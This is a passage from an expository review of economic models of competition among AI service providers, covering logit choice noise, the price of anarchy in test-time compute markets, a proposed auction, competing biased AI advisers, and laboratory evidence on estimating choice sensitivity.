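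If users err, a price cut can also harm them. A lower price helps the provider's existing customers but attracts others who would have been better off elsewhere. The harm outweighs the benefit when an offer's value is more than 1/β below the average value users get. At β = 0.3, for example, cutting the price of provider 2's $12.50 answers by ten cents would lower users' average welfare by 0.4 cents, because slightly more users would buy those answers. Under the log-sum, a price cut never makes users worse off.

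When β is low, the log-sum is implausibly high. At β = 0.1, with the providers in the same modes, it is $11.30 per query, although even a perfectly accurate answer is worth only $2. For a service like this one, noise that large could not mostly reflect users' tastes.

### Noise that saves effort

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive logit choice from a third assumption. Their users could learn the exact value of every offer but choose not to, because paying attention is costly. The cost is proportional to the information a user takes in, measured by how much it reduces the user's uncertainty. The best plan for such a user leads to the shares

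share of option i = pᵢ × exp(βVᵢ) / (sum of p × exp(βV) over all options),

where pᵢ is how often the user picks option i on average, across all the situations that might arise, and 1/β is the cost of a unit of information. If the options look equally good before the user investigates, every p is the same and the ordinary logit formula remains.

These users do make mistakes, but avoiding them would cost more than it is worth. Their welfare is the share-weighted value minus the cost of attention, which works out as

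(1/β) × ln(sum of p × exp(βV) over all options).

With p = 1/3 for each option, this is $0.33 at β = 1, so users use about 2.4 cents' worth of attention to get 36 cents of value. The formula is the log-sum minus a constant, so a price cut benefits users as much as it does when the noise reflects taste. But an identical second listing doesn't benefit them, because a user who knows the two listings are the same treats them as one option.

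| At β = 1 | Taste | Error | Costly attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' welfare per query | $1.43 | $0.36 | $0.33 |
| Gain if provider 1 cuts its price by a cent | 0.41¢ | 0.49¢ | 0.41¢ |
| Gain if provider 1 lists its offer twice | 35¢ | 5.6¢ | none |

Market shares cannot show which of the three accounts applies, because all three fit the same shares. An experiment that gave some users free, accurate information about quality could help. Users with settled tastes would not change their choices, while users who had misjudged the offers would.

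### The price of anarchy with noisy users

Artola Velasco and colleagues treat the noise as error. They define welfare as

W = sum over providers of share × (quality − cost) + V0 × share who abstain.

Prices cancel out of welfare, as they did with perfectly rational users. So when providers set prices freely, the margins that noise creates are mainly a transfer from users to providers, and they reduce welfare only by changing what users choose.

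The table compares this measure with one that treats the noise as taste, by adding H/β, for the running example at β = 1.

| Provider 1, provider 2 | Welfare if noise is error | Welfare if noise is taste |
|---|---|---|
| High, low (the equilibrium) | $0.50 | $1.58 |
| Low, low | $0.76 | $1.76 |
| Low, high | $0.86 | $1.42 |
| High, high | $0.51 | $1.16 |

If the noise is error, the price of anarchy is 0.86/0.50, or 1.70, compared with 1.44 when users are perfectly rational. In the best outcome, provider 2 offers only its $12.50 answers, because almost nobody then chooses it by mistake. If the noise is taste, the users who choose provider 2 have a reason to, so in the best outcome it still offers its affordable mode, and the price of anarchy is 1.11. At β = 10 the price of anarchy is 1.53 if the noise is error and 1.44 if it is taste, and the two converge as β rises.

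Theorem 4 of *Test-Time Compute Games* gives a general lower bound. Suppose that every provider used the mode with the largest difference between quality and cost, and let W* be that difference for the provider whose offer users would then value most. Let W† be the same difference for the market leader in equilibrium. Up to higher-order terms,

price of anarchy ≥ 1 + (W* − W†)/W* + f(β),

where f(β) shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βΔV), and ΔV is the market leader's advantage over the next provider, in whichever of the two situations it is smaller.

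In the running example, W* is $1.15 and W† is $0.80, so the bound is 1.30 with perfectly rational users. The true price of anarchy is higher, at 1.44, because the bound drops the higher-order terms. The function f is negative, so noise weakens the bound, but this does not mean that noise makes the market more efficient. The formula in the proof gives an f of about −3 at β = 1, −0.37 at β = 10 and −0.06 at β = 20. A price of anarchy is never below 1 by definition, so the bound is informative for this market only when β is above roughly 11.

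Even if all providers used their best modes, users might not choose the provider that adds the most to welfare, because they compare quality with price rather than cost. Suppose one service has a quality of $2 and a cost of $1, and another has a quality of $1.20 and a cost of $0.30. The first adds more to welfare, $1 against $0.90. With a 25% markup on cost, however, the first offers users only $0.75, while the second offers them $0.825.

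### Simulated markets for mathematical answers

Artola Velasco and colleagues measured the accuracy and output length of twelve small language models to estimate the waste in more realistic markets. In one market, nine providers each run a different model from the Llama or Qwen families. Each model answers grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K by generating between 1 and 64 answers and submitting the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. In the other market, three providers run reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers could not set these models' reasoning effort directly, so they generated 32 outputs per question and sorted them by length into five levels.

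The paper takes prices from companies that host the models and estimates costs by assuming a 25% markup. It describes $0.008 as the value of one percentage point of accuracy, but its results fit only if $0.008 is the value of 100% accuracy, which makes a point worth $0.00008. At the paper's main setting of β = 1,000 per dollar, an extra point therefore raises the log-odds of choosing a provider by 0.08, not 8. Users choosing between two equally priced providers, one 95% accurate and the other 85%, split only about 69 to 31.

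When all providers start with the least compute and adjust one step at a time until they reach equilibrium, the nine-provider market has a price of anarchy of 1.19, which means it loses 16% of the achievable welfare. The market for reasoning models loses about 0.6%. The nine-provider market's price of anarchy barely changes (1.18) if users consider a model worthless when its accuracy is below 70%.

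One reason for the difference is that the second market has less to waste. Users there pay an average of 0.18 thousandths of a dollar for a service that leaves them 7.1 thousandths of value, while users in the first pay 1.2 thousandths for 5.5 thousandths. The method may also hide some waste, because the researchers discarded outputs longer than 2,048 tokens (word fragments), where excessive compute would be easiest to find. After also discarding outputs with almost no reasoning, they kept only 58.5% of the reasoning models' outputs on GSM8K.

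The table shows how the nine-provider market changes with β, and includes an auction that the paper proposes as a replacement. Amounts are in thousandths of a dollar per query.

| | β = 200 | β = 1,000 | β = 100,000 | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per query | 32 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Price | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Users' value | 4.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Providers' profit | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
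| Welfare | 4.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Noisier users get worse service for two reasons. They choose poor offers more often, and providers sell more compute because these users react less to differences between offers. Welfare is about a third lower at β = 200 than at β = 100,000, where choices are less noisy. For the reasoning models, it falls only from 7.4 to 6.5.

Smaller markups do not solve the problem. With an assumed markup of 5% instead of 25%, the nine providers generated the same number of answers at each β. Each provider compares the profits from its modes, and dividing all its margins by the same number does not change how those profits rank.

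These results depend on treating the noise as error. With nine providers and the option to abstain, H/β can reach 2.3 thousandths of a dollar at β = 1,000 and 11.5 thousandths at β = 200. If the noise were taste, H/β would count as welfare, and at β = 200 it could be more than twice the welfare the paper reports.

### An auction in place of a market

In the proposed auction, a user sends a platform some sample queries. Each provider bids a quality and a price, and the platform gives the whole task to the provider with the largest difference between them. The user does not pay the price in the winning bid. The payment is instead

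payment = winner's quality − value offered by the runner-up,

so the user ends up with exactly the value that the runner-up offered.

A provider does best to bid its true cost, using the mode with the largest difference between quality and cost.

1. The winner's own price does not appear in the payment. Bidding above cost therefore cannot raise its profit, but it may lose the task.
2. Bidding below cost changes the result only if the provider would otherwise have lost. The payment would then be less than its cost.
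3. If it wins, its profit is its quality minus its cost minus the runner-up's value. It cannot change the runner-up's value, so it maximises quality minus cost, which is also its contribution to welfare.

The price of anarchy is therefore 1. In the running example, provider 1 bids its low mode at $0.25, an offer worth $1.15, and provider 2 bids its low mode at $0.50, an offer worth $0.50. Provider 1 wins, the user pays $0.90 and provider 1 earns $0.65. This matches the outcome of free price competition with perfectly rational users. Total welfare is 35 cents higher than in the winner-take-all compute game, but users get $0.50 instead of $0.55. The auction makes users better off only if they would otherwise err enough, as at β = 1, where they get $0.36 without it.

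In the simulations at β = 1,000, the auction raises users' value by 29% and welfare by 25% in the nine-provider market, while profits fall by 28%, from 0.25 to 0.18 thousandths of a dollar per query. In the market for reasoning models, users' value rises by 2.8% and welfare by 4%. Profits there triple, from 0.04 to 0.12 thousandths of a dollar per query, because providers earned very little before the auction.

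The 25% gain is more than the 19% that a price of anarchy of 1.19 would allow, because the auction also removes users' errors. Better modes alone would raise welfare from 5.8 to about 6.9 thousandths of a dollar, and sending every query to the best provider adds the remaining 0.4. But if users had good reasons for choosing other providers, sending them all to one would be a loss. In the nine-provider market, users gain 1.6 thousandths of a dollar from the auction. If the noise were taste, the lost variety would outweigh that gain whenever the market had been at least as evenly divided as one with five equal options. In that case, the auction would probably make users worse off in the market for reasoning models, where they gain only 0.2 thousandths.

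When the noise is error, the auction can also benefit the winner at users' expense. On AIME, a set of difficult high-school mathematics contest problems, users of the reasoning models get 49.0 thousandths of a dollar at β = 100,000 in the ordinary market, but only 45.8 in the auction. The winner makes a profit of 3.92, compared with the market average of 0.07. Users are worse off in the auction even at β = 200. Only 3.1% of these models' outputs on AIME passed the length filter, so the accuracies are unreliable. Users gain much more from the auction when providers are closely matched and users are noisy, as in the first column of the table.

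The platform also has to measure quality. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that providers have no incentive to exaggerate if the payment depends on the quality the platform finds in the delivered answers. Measuring quality this way is practical for code or mathematics, but harder for a medical opinion whose accuracy may never become clear. Providers could also collude, since each one's payment depends on another's bid.

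### Noisy users with biased advisers

So far, noise has reduced welfare unless it reflects taste. Collina and colleagues study a market in which noise can also help protect users. Each provider in this market offers an AI adviser and has a stake in what users do with the advice. For instance, a drug company that offers a medical AI may want patients to recover but also want doctors to prescribe its own drug.

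Each adviser first commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how it responds to anything the user writes. The user talks to all the advisers, honestly reports at each round how good each action seems, and updates these estimates correctly. The user then picks an action by the logit rule, so the noise affects the final action, such as which drug to prescribe, and not the choice of provider. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so β has no unit here.

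The main assumption, *market alignment*, is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, is within a of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. Suppose the user is a doctor whose payoff is the patient's health. One adviser's payoff is the patient's health plus 0.1 if the doctor prescribes drug A and minus 0.1 if the doctor prescribes drug B, and another adviser has the opposite bias. The average of the two advisers' payoffs exactly matches the doctor's, even though each adviser is biased.

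The argument for why competition then helps the user has three steps.

1. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to a fully helpful conversation rule.
2. Suppose the user would end up acting the same way whichever adviser made that switch. Averaging the advisers' payoffs with the alignment weights then shows that the switch would not raise the average.
3. This average matches the user's payoff to within a, both before and after the switch. The user's equilibrium payoff is therefore at most 2a below what a fully helpful adviser would provide.

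Noise helps in step 2. If a perfectly rational user learns the value of each action only approximately, a tiny difference between two advisers' explanations can change the decision. Suppose two drugs are almost equally good for the patient, but the advisers care a great deal about which one the doctor chooses. A difference of 0.004 in the estimated gap between the drugs could move a rational doctor entirely from one to the other. With logit choice at β = 24, the same difference changes the probability of choosing either drug by at most 2.4 percentage points.

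Collina and colleagues therefore replace the supposition in step 2 with a *closeness condition*. For any two advisers, the distribution of outcomes if one switches must be within δ of the distribution if the other does. The guarantee then falls by δ. If a helpful adviser lets the user estimate every action's value to within an error e, the condition holds with

δ ≤ exp(4βe) − 1.

Putting the pieces together, and ignoring a small chance that the conversation fails, gives

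user's payoff ≥ best possible payoff − 2a − 2e − (exp(4βe) − 1) − ln(M)/β,

where M is the number of actions. The last term is the earlier limit on what errors can cost. A higher β shrinks this term but increases the one before it, because an accurate user reacts more strongly to small differences in estimates. The table shows the size of the two terms, and of the total shortfall, with ten actions, e = 0.001 and perfect market alignment.

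| β | Cost of noisy choice | Cost of sensitivity | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The guarantee is strongest when β is about √(ln(M)/(4e)), which is 24 here. The table shows only the theorem's guarantee, so users with a β of 100 might still do very well in practice. If an adviser can reveal everything it knows, e is zero and a higher β always improves the guarantee.

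Otherwise, the user and the adviser can repeatedly exchange estimates until they agree. Agreement implies accurate estimates under a condition called *information substitutes* (roughly, each party's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's). But the published bounds show only that this guarantee is possible in principle. With ten actions and a 1% chance of failure, they require about 3 × 10²⁷ rounds to reach an error of 0.001, far more than any real conversation could have.

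### Doubts about the guarantee

Market alignment is hard to satisfy when all the advisers share a bias. Biases towards rival drugs cancel out when averaged, but a shared bias towards buying more compute, or towards spending more time with AI, does not. Providers in the compute game share this kind of bias. If every adviser's payoff includes an extra 0.2 when the user picks the expensive option, the alignment error a is 0.1 and the guarantee falls by 0.2.

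Collina and colleagues test the assumption by comparing weighted combinations of language models with the best single model. They asked one model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and created 100 advisers by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single adviser. For film ratings, where the target was people's average rating, the error was about 71% lower. A simple average did worse than the best single adviser on the films, so the improvement there depended on the choice of weights. On survey questions about American politics and culture, combinations of nine language models matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

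These tests are encouraging but less demanding than the theorem's condition. They measure the average error, while the theorem requires a small error for every action in every state. Rewording a prompt also produces differences that scatter around a target and tend to cancel out, so the tests don't cover the shared commercial interests that would cause trouble.

The model also oddly assumes that the user knows every adviser's conversation rule and draws exactly the right conclusions from what each one writes, but makes mistakes only when choosing the final action. Real users of biased advisers are more likely to go wrong earlier, by trusting a confident answer too much. Collina and colleagues suggest that a rational user could instead adopt the logit rule deliberately, as a commitment that encourages advisers to be informative. But when the time came to act, such a user would prefer to break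 the commitment and take the best action.

The theorem also assumes that the advisers reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this may be computationally unrealistic. They simulated a simpler version, with up to six advisers, in which a perfectly rational user picks the single most useful adviser. The user always did at least as well as the theory for that version predicts, and adding a second adviser usually brought a large improvement. The simulations do not test the guarantee for noisy users.

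### Many users and personalised advice

Assuming a single user with one set of preferences is also restrictive. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users who want different things. Each user now consults only the most useful provider, without noise. The result depends on whether providers can treat users differently.

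Suppose two providers know a fact that two users need. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 acts on the fact and 2/3 if user 2 remains uninformed and does nothing. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users reversed. If each provider must give everyone the same advice, informing one user informs both. When both providers stay silent, each gets 2/3, and either would get only 1/3 by disclosing the fact, so silence is an equilibrium.

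With personalised advice, provider 1 can inform user 1 alone, whatever provider 2 does, and provider 2 can do the same for user 2. Both users learn the fact, and each provider ends up with 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent. Competition for individual users thus leads the providers to reveal information that they would jointly prefer to withhold.

More generally, the paper proves that with personalised advice every user does nearly as well, in every equilibrium, as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the relevant providers know. This requires a version of market alignment in which each provider's payoff is a sum of separate parts for separate users. The guarantee still holds when a new user with arbitrary preferences arrives, whereas without personalisation it can fail. Without personalisation, the paper's guarantees also need a stronger condition, that each relevant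 provider's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. In tests on survey data, the errors in fitting this condition were about 40% larger.

Neither paper covers users who choose noisily between advisers, as users do in the compute game. The proof for personalised advice relies on a provider winning all of a user's queries by offering slightly more useful advice. Under the logit rule, that provider would win only some of them, and the rest would still go to advisers with worse intentions.

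## How well the logit rule describes real choices

Many of the results so far depend on the size of β. Artola Velasco and colleagues based their value of β on laboratory games rather than on people choosing AI services. Laboratory research shows how to estimate β and why an estimate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

### Estimating β from choices

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which finds the β that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose that 100 users face the running example, with provider 1 in high mode and provider 2 in low mode. Of these, 41 choose provider 1, 35 choose provider 2 and 24 abstain. The logarithm of the probability of these choices is, apart from a constant,

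41 × ln s₁ + 35 × ln s₂ + 24 × ln s₀,

where the shares s come from the logit formula and depend on β. At the maximum, the slope of this expression with respect to β is zero, which gives a simple condition:

average value of the options that users chose = average value that the model predicts.

*Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) proves a version of this condition for games. In the example, users chose options worth 35.7 cents on average. The model predicts 30.8 cents at β = 0 and 55 cents when β is infinite, and it matches the observed average at β = 0.975.

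With 100 choices, the estimate of β has a standard error of 0.47, so the data are compatible with any β between about 0.1 and 1.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes around 10,000 choices. The estimate would be infinite if every user chose provider 1, and zero if users' choices were worth less than 30.8 cents on average.

### Careless users or badly measured value

Only the product of β and the scale of value can be estimated from choices. Bland and Turocy prove that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the set of possible logit equilibria unchanged, because dividing β by that number cancels the effect.

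In a market, prices can settle the scale. If A is a service's accuracy in percentage points, P is its price and w is the value of one point in dollars, the logit rule depends on

βV = βw × A − β × P.

In the simulated markets, β = 1,000 and w = $0.00008, so an extra point of accuracy adds 0.08 to the log-odds. It would add the same amount with β = 10 and w = $0.008, so an analyst who saw only accuracies and market shares could not tell the two cases apart. But a price rise of a tenth of a cent lowers the log-odds by 1 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second.

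The price changes have to be unrelated to quality, however. If a provider raises its price whenever it improves its service in ways the analyst cannot see, users will appear to ignore prices.

Mistakes in measuring value usually make users look more careless than they are. Suppose that users have a β of 10 per dollar and like provider 2's writing style enough to pay 10 cents for it. An analyst who doesn't know this estimates provider 1's advantage at 17.5 cents, when it is actually 7.5 cents. The log-odds of choosing provider 1 over provider 2 are 10 × 0.075 = 0.75, so the analyst divides 0.75 by 0.175 and concludes that β is about 4.3 per dollar.

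Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found choices that no β could explain. Each player had a safe action, which paid 160 or 200, and a risky one, which paid 10 or 370. If players care only about average payoffs, the second player chooses the risky action 53% of the time in the Nash equilibrium and at least half the time in any logit equilibrium. In the experiment, second players chose it only 35% of the time, and they favoured the safe action in all six sessions.

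The problem was that the model measured value by average payoff, which overstates what a chance of a large payoff is worth to people who dislike risk. The researchers had separately measured the same participants' attitudes to risk by asking them to choose between lotteries. When they included these attitudes in the logit model, its prediction came very close to the actual choices.

AI users may also dislike risk. Some would pay extra for a service with predictable errors or bills, and that choice would look like a mistake in a model based only on average accuracy and average price.

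### Experience and stakes

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper fitted the logit model to several earlier experiments. One was a version of matching pennies by Jack Ochs. The row player gets 4 if the players choose up and left and 1 if they choose down and right, and the column player gets 1 in the other two cases. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses up half the time and the column player chooses left 20% of the time.

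Bland and Turocy reproduced these fits exactly and compared them with a simpler method. McKelvey and Palfrey's method finds the logit equilibrium closest to the data. The simpler method calculates each action's payoff against the opponents' actual choices, then treats each player's choice as an ordinary decision. The coefficients below use McKelvey and Palfrey's payoff units, in which each player's best outcome is worth 1.11.

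| Rounds | Row plays up | Column plays left | β, equilibrium method | β, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | Infinite | 0 |

Experience seems to have made players more accurate by rounds 33 to 48, when the two methods agree. But for the last four rounds, players are estimated to be perfectly rational under one method and to choose at random under the other.

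In those rounds, both players more often chose the action that earned less on average, so the simpler method gives a β of zero. The equilibrium method fits only logit equilibria, and at every finite β above zero the row player chooses up more than half the time. In the data, the row player chose up less than half the time, so the best fit is the Nash equilibrium, where β is infinite. An infinite β can therefore come from data that no logit equilibrium fits well.

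This disagreement does not arise for users who choose among posted offers. The value of an offer does not depend on other users' choices, so both methods solve the same problem.

Higher stakes should also make choices more accurate if β is constant. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this prediction and found little support. Together with Laury and Holt's experiments, this suggests that errors grow with the stakes. A modeller who moves from services that cost a cent to services that cost a dollar should therefore probably lower β.

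The same paper found that a model with different coefficients for different players fitted significantly better. Ignoring such differences can mislead in a market too. If half of the users in the running example have a β of 50 and the other half a β of 1, provider 1 gets 71% of demand, provider 2 gets 17%, and 12% of users abstain. No single β produces these shares, because the odds between the two providers imply a β of 8.0, while the odds between provider 1 and abstaining imply 3.2.

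### Does a coefficient carry over to other settings?

The best evidence that a logit coefficient from one game can be used to predict behavior in another is the pricing experiment by Capra and others described earlier, where such a coefficient predicted average prices fairly well.

Other attempts have been less successful. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) notes that researchers typically estimate a new coefficient for every version of an experiment. It cites a formal test that rejected the hypothesis that errors follow a single distribution, and work by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted behaviour poorly across games.

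Goeree and colleagues' 2002 paper shows that attitudes to risk can carry over better than noise. The researchers estimated both from three sets of matching-pennies experiments. Their measure of risk aversion was almost identical in all three, at 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44. The noise level, which corresponds to 1/β, was 0.010, 0.042 and 0.150, a fifteenfold range. (Some of this variation may come from differences in how the experiments measured payoffs.)

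The β values between 4 and 16 used in the simulated AI markets are a rough guess, because they were estimated from the choices of people who saw a table of payoffs and tried to predict an opponent. An AI user has no opponent to predict but often cannot see the payoffs, since it is hard to judge an answer's accuracy. These differences could push β in opposite directions, and only data on AI users' choices could show which effect is larger.

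### Can the data prove the theory wrong?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) includes Nash equilibrium as a special case, so adding β can only improve the fit. Haile and colleagues ask how much a good fit shows. They prove that if the errors can have any distribution with an average of zero, QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has some chance of being played. This remains true if the errors must be either independent or identically distributed, but not if they must be both.

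A two-option example from Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper, adapted here to the two AI providers, shows how this works. Suppose users correctly value provider 1 at $0.55. They overrate provider 2, the worse offer, by $0.35 with 90% probability and underrate it by $3.15 with 10% probability. The average error is zero, but 90% of users choose provider 2.

Two errors with the same distribution can produce the same result if they are not independent. For example, suppose the error on provider 1 is uniformly distributed between −$1.75 and $1.75, and the error on provider 2 is 35 cents higher, except that when this would exceed $1.75, we subtract $3.50 to bring it back into the range. Both errors then have the same distribution, but provider 2's is higher 90% of the time.

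Goeree and colleagues' answer is *regular QRE*, which restricts choice probabilities directly instead of starting from errors. It requires four properties:

- every action has a positive probability (*interiority*);
- probabilities change smoothly with payoffs (*continuity*);
- raising one action's payoff, while the others stay the same, makes that action more likely (*responsiveness*); and
- actions with higher payoffs are more likely than actions with lower payoffs (*monotonicity*).

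Monotonicity rules out both examples above, because provider 2 cannot get 90% of the market with the worse offer. Goeree and colleagues add in their 2018 introduction that researchers nearly always assume independent and identically distributed errors, which is enough to give QRE testable predictions. They point out that the same objection would apply to ordinary logit and probit models of individual choice, where economists also make this assumption.

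This defence works for the logit rule itself, but it relies on the independence that the clone problem calls into question. Haile and colleagues note that nested and mixed logit, which economists use to avoid that problem, can violate monotonicity. Suppose 60% of users value service A 10 cents more than service B, and the other 40% value B $1 more. B is worth 34 cents more on average, but A gets 60% of the market if users choose accurately. Market data may therefore violate monotonicity only because users differ.

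Haile and colleagues also propose tests that require only that the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. The errors need not be independent or identically distributed. Two of these tests are easy to apply to users choosing among posted offers.

When several offers improve by different amounts, the share of the most improved option cannot fall. Neither can the combined share of the two most improved options, the three most improved, and so on. For example, if provider 1 cuts its price by 10 cents and provider 2 by 4 cents, provider 1's share cannot fall and the proportion of users who abstain cannot rise, but provider 2's share may rise or fall.

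The other test is whether adding an option ever increases an existing option's share, which it must not. If adding an overpriced premium plan led more users to buy the standard plan, no fixed distribution of errors could explain the change.

A good fit is most informative when the model could easily have failed. Haile and colleagues give an example from McKelvey and Palfrey's data, a game in which each player has three actions. Unless the coefficient is very small, the logit model gives one of the actions almost no chance. It can then match essentially any division between the other two, as long as the Nash action is at least as common as the other. Because one coefficient is being fitted to one number, the match is weak evidence for the model.

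When users must choose between two providers, the logit rule can match any market shares in which the better offer leads, given the right β. But with three options, there may be no β that fits, as was the case for the mixture of users who produced shares of 71%, 17% and 12%.

*M equilibrium* is a looser alternative to QRE. It requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones, but it doesn't specify how much more often. Players may also have inaccurate beliefs about one another, as long as they still rank their own actions correctly. It therefore predicts a set of outcomes rather than a single point for each β.

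When users know the average values of posted offers, M equilibrium requires only that the shares rank in the same order as those values. In the running example, provider 1 must have the largest share, provider 2 the second largest and abstaining the smallest. A sixth of all possible divisions meet this condition, including 71%, 17% and 12%. But a provider cannot calculate its best price from the ranking, because the margin formula requires the rate at which customers leave, which the ranking does not provide.

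### Students who play doctors

Laboratory experiments have also put people in the role of providers facing logit demand. In *Changing Preferences*, Byambadalai, Ma and Wiesen (2023) had 361 people, mostly students, act as doctors. Each chose a quality of care from 0 to 10 for 100 imaginary patients. A doctor earned a fixed payment per patient, minus a cost that rose with the square of the quality. Patients benefited in proportion to quality, and the researchers donated these benefits to a charity that pays for eye surgery.

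Each participant made decisions as a monopolist, against one rival, and against three rivals. In the competitive markets, a doctor's share of patients was proportional to exp(b × quality), where b was the benefit per unit of quality. Because the researchers imposed this logit rule, the experiment shows how people acting as providers respond to it, but not whether real patients follow it.

Average quality was 4.31 in monopoly, 8.02 with two doctors and 8.35 with four. Byambadalai and colleagues assume that participants chose exactly what they wanted and estimate how much weight each gave to patients' benefit. They find that this weight fell under competition. In their account, competition made people less altruistic, but the need to attract patients raised quality by more than the loss of altruism lowered it.

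Ge and Godager (2021), in *Data from an incentivized laboratory experiment on strategic medical choices*, describe an experiment with 136 students and the same payments, costs and benefits. Their analysis, *Predicting strategic medical choices*, keeps the students' preferences fixed and lets the randomness of their choices vary between markets. It finds that competition can change behaviour substantially without changing preferences, because choices become less random. The fixed-preference model also precisely predicted behaviour in games not used to estimate it.

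Some of Byambadalai and colleagues' own figures support the explanation based on randomness. In 15 of their 16 competitive settings, the average estimated weight on patients' benefit is negative. Taken literally, this means the typical participant gave up profit to keep money from eye patients. The estimates are negative because the model does not allow for random errors in choice, so it treats any quality below the most profitable level as evidence of a dislike of helping patients.

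For example, when the payment was 10, the cost coefficient 0.1 and the benefit 1, two doctors who cared only about profit would both have chosen a quality of 8. Concern for patients could only have raised that choice, yet the average quality chosen was 7.09. Random errors are a simpler explanation, since there is more room for mistakes below 8 than above it.

The monopoly results are harder to interpret. The standard deviation of choices was 3.14, almost exactly what picking one of the 11 qualities at random would produce (3.16), but people who differ widely in their concern for patients could produce the same spread. A participant with settled preferences, unlike one who picks at random, should choose similar qualities for similar patients. The overall averages and spreads don't show whether participants did this.

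The experiment also tested a central prediction of the theory, that providers offer more when users are more sensitive to value. Doubling the benefit b doubles the coefficient in the patients' logit rule. At the payment and cost just mentioned, two doctors who cared only about profit and could choose any quality should have raised quality from about 6.8 to 8.2, but the participants raised it only from 6.94 to 7.09. They responded much more to payment. Across all the two-doctor markets, raising the payment from 10 to 15 increased average quality from 7.44 to 8.60.

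This weak response is a reason to be cautious about models in which providers know β and adjust to it exactly. The students had a calculator that showed the effect of each choice, but they could not learn from individual results, whereas a company can test its settings on real customers.

### Inertia, defaults and reputation

In the running example, Provider 2 can keep customers even if nobody makes random errors. Three other explanations can account for the same shares at a given moment, but they predict different reactions when an offer changes. The calculations below leave out abstention for simplicity.

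With *inertia*, users compare offers only occasionally. Suppose provider 2 has the whole market when provider 1 enters with an offer worth 17.5 cents more. Each month, a tenth of provider 2's remaining customers compare the two offers and switch. After 12 months, provider 1 has 72% of the market, and fitting the logit rule to that share gives a β of 5.3. After 24 months it has 92%, which gives a β of 14. The estimate keeps rising even though everyone who compares the offers chooses correctly. A company that treated the first estimate as permanent would expect to keep many of its customers while offering slightly less than its rival, but it would gradually lose them all.

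*Defaults* give a provider a share that barely responds to value. If provider 2's assistant comes with users' software, 30% of users keep it, and the rest choose the best offer, provider 2 gets 30% of the market. A logit model matches that share with a β of 4.8. If provider 2 then makes its service 10 cents worse, the model predicts that its share will fall to 21%. In this example the share stays at 30%, at least until the service becomes bad enough for those users to look for another one.

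In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, reputation multiplies a provider's logit weight. If β is 10 and provider 2 has a reputation of 70%, against 30% for provider 1, provider 2's better reputation is worth ln(70/30)/10, or 8.5 cents, which cancels almost half of provider 1's advantage. An analyst who ignored reputation would estimate β at 5.2. Data on price changes would correct this error, because a 5-cent price cut by provider 1 would raise the log-odds of choosing it by 0.5 whatever the reputations were, which gives the right β of 10.

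Estimates based on price changes are wrong when there is inertia, because few users react at once. A reliable estimate needs data from long enough after a change for most users to have reconsidered, but competitors may have changed their own offers by then.

Inertia and defaults probably explain more of users' choices than noise does for monthly subscriptions and for assistants built into phones or office software, where users who do nothing stay with their current provider. They are less convincing explanations for software developers who can reach many models through one interface and switch with little effort. A natural explanation for these developers' choices is that their needs differ, which fits the usage data from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues. *Demand for LLMs* also supports this explanation but does not estimate β.

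Offering the same users the same choice twice would help to separate these explanations. In the running example at β = 1, users whose errors are independent each time would choose the same provider both times only 35% of the time. Users with settled needs, habits or loyalties would nearly always repeat their choice, even if they produced the same market shares.

Users with a lasting false belief about a service would also repeat their choice, so a researcher would need to ask what they believe. In the laboratory experiment in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) recorded players' actions and what they expected their opponents to do. A study of AI services could similarly ask users to estimate each provider's accuracy before they choose. If users chose the best offer according to their own estimates, better information would help them more than a simpler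 way of comparing prices.
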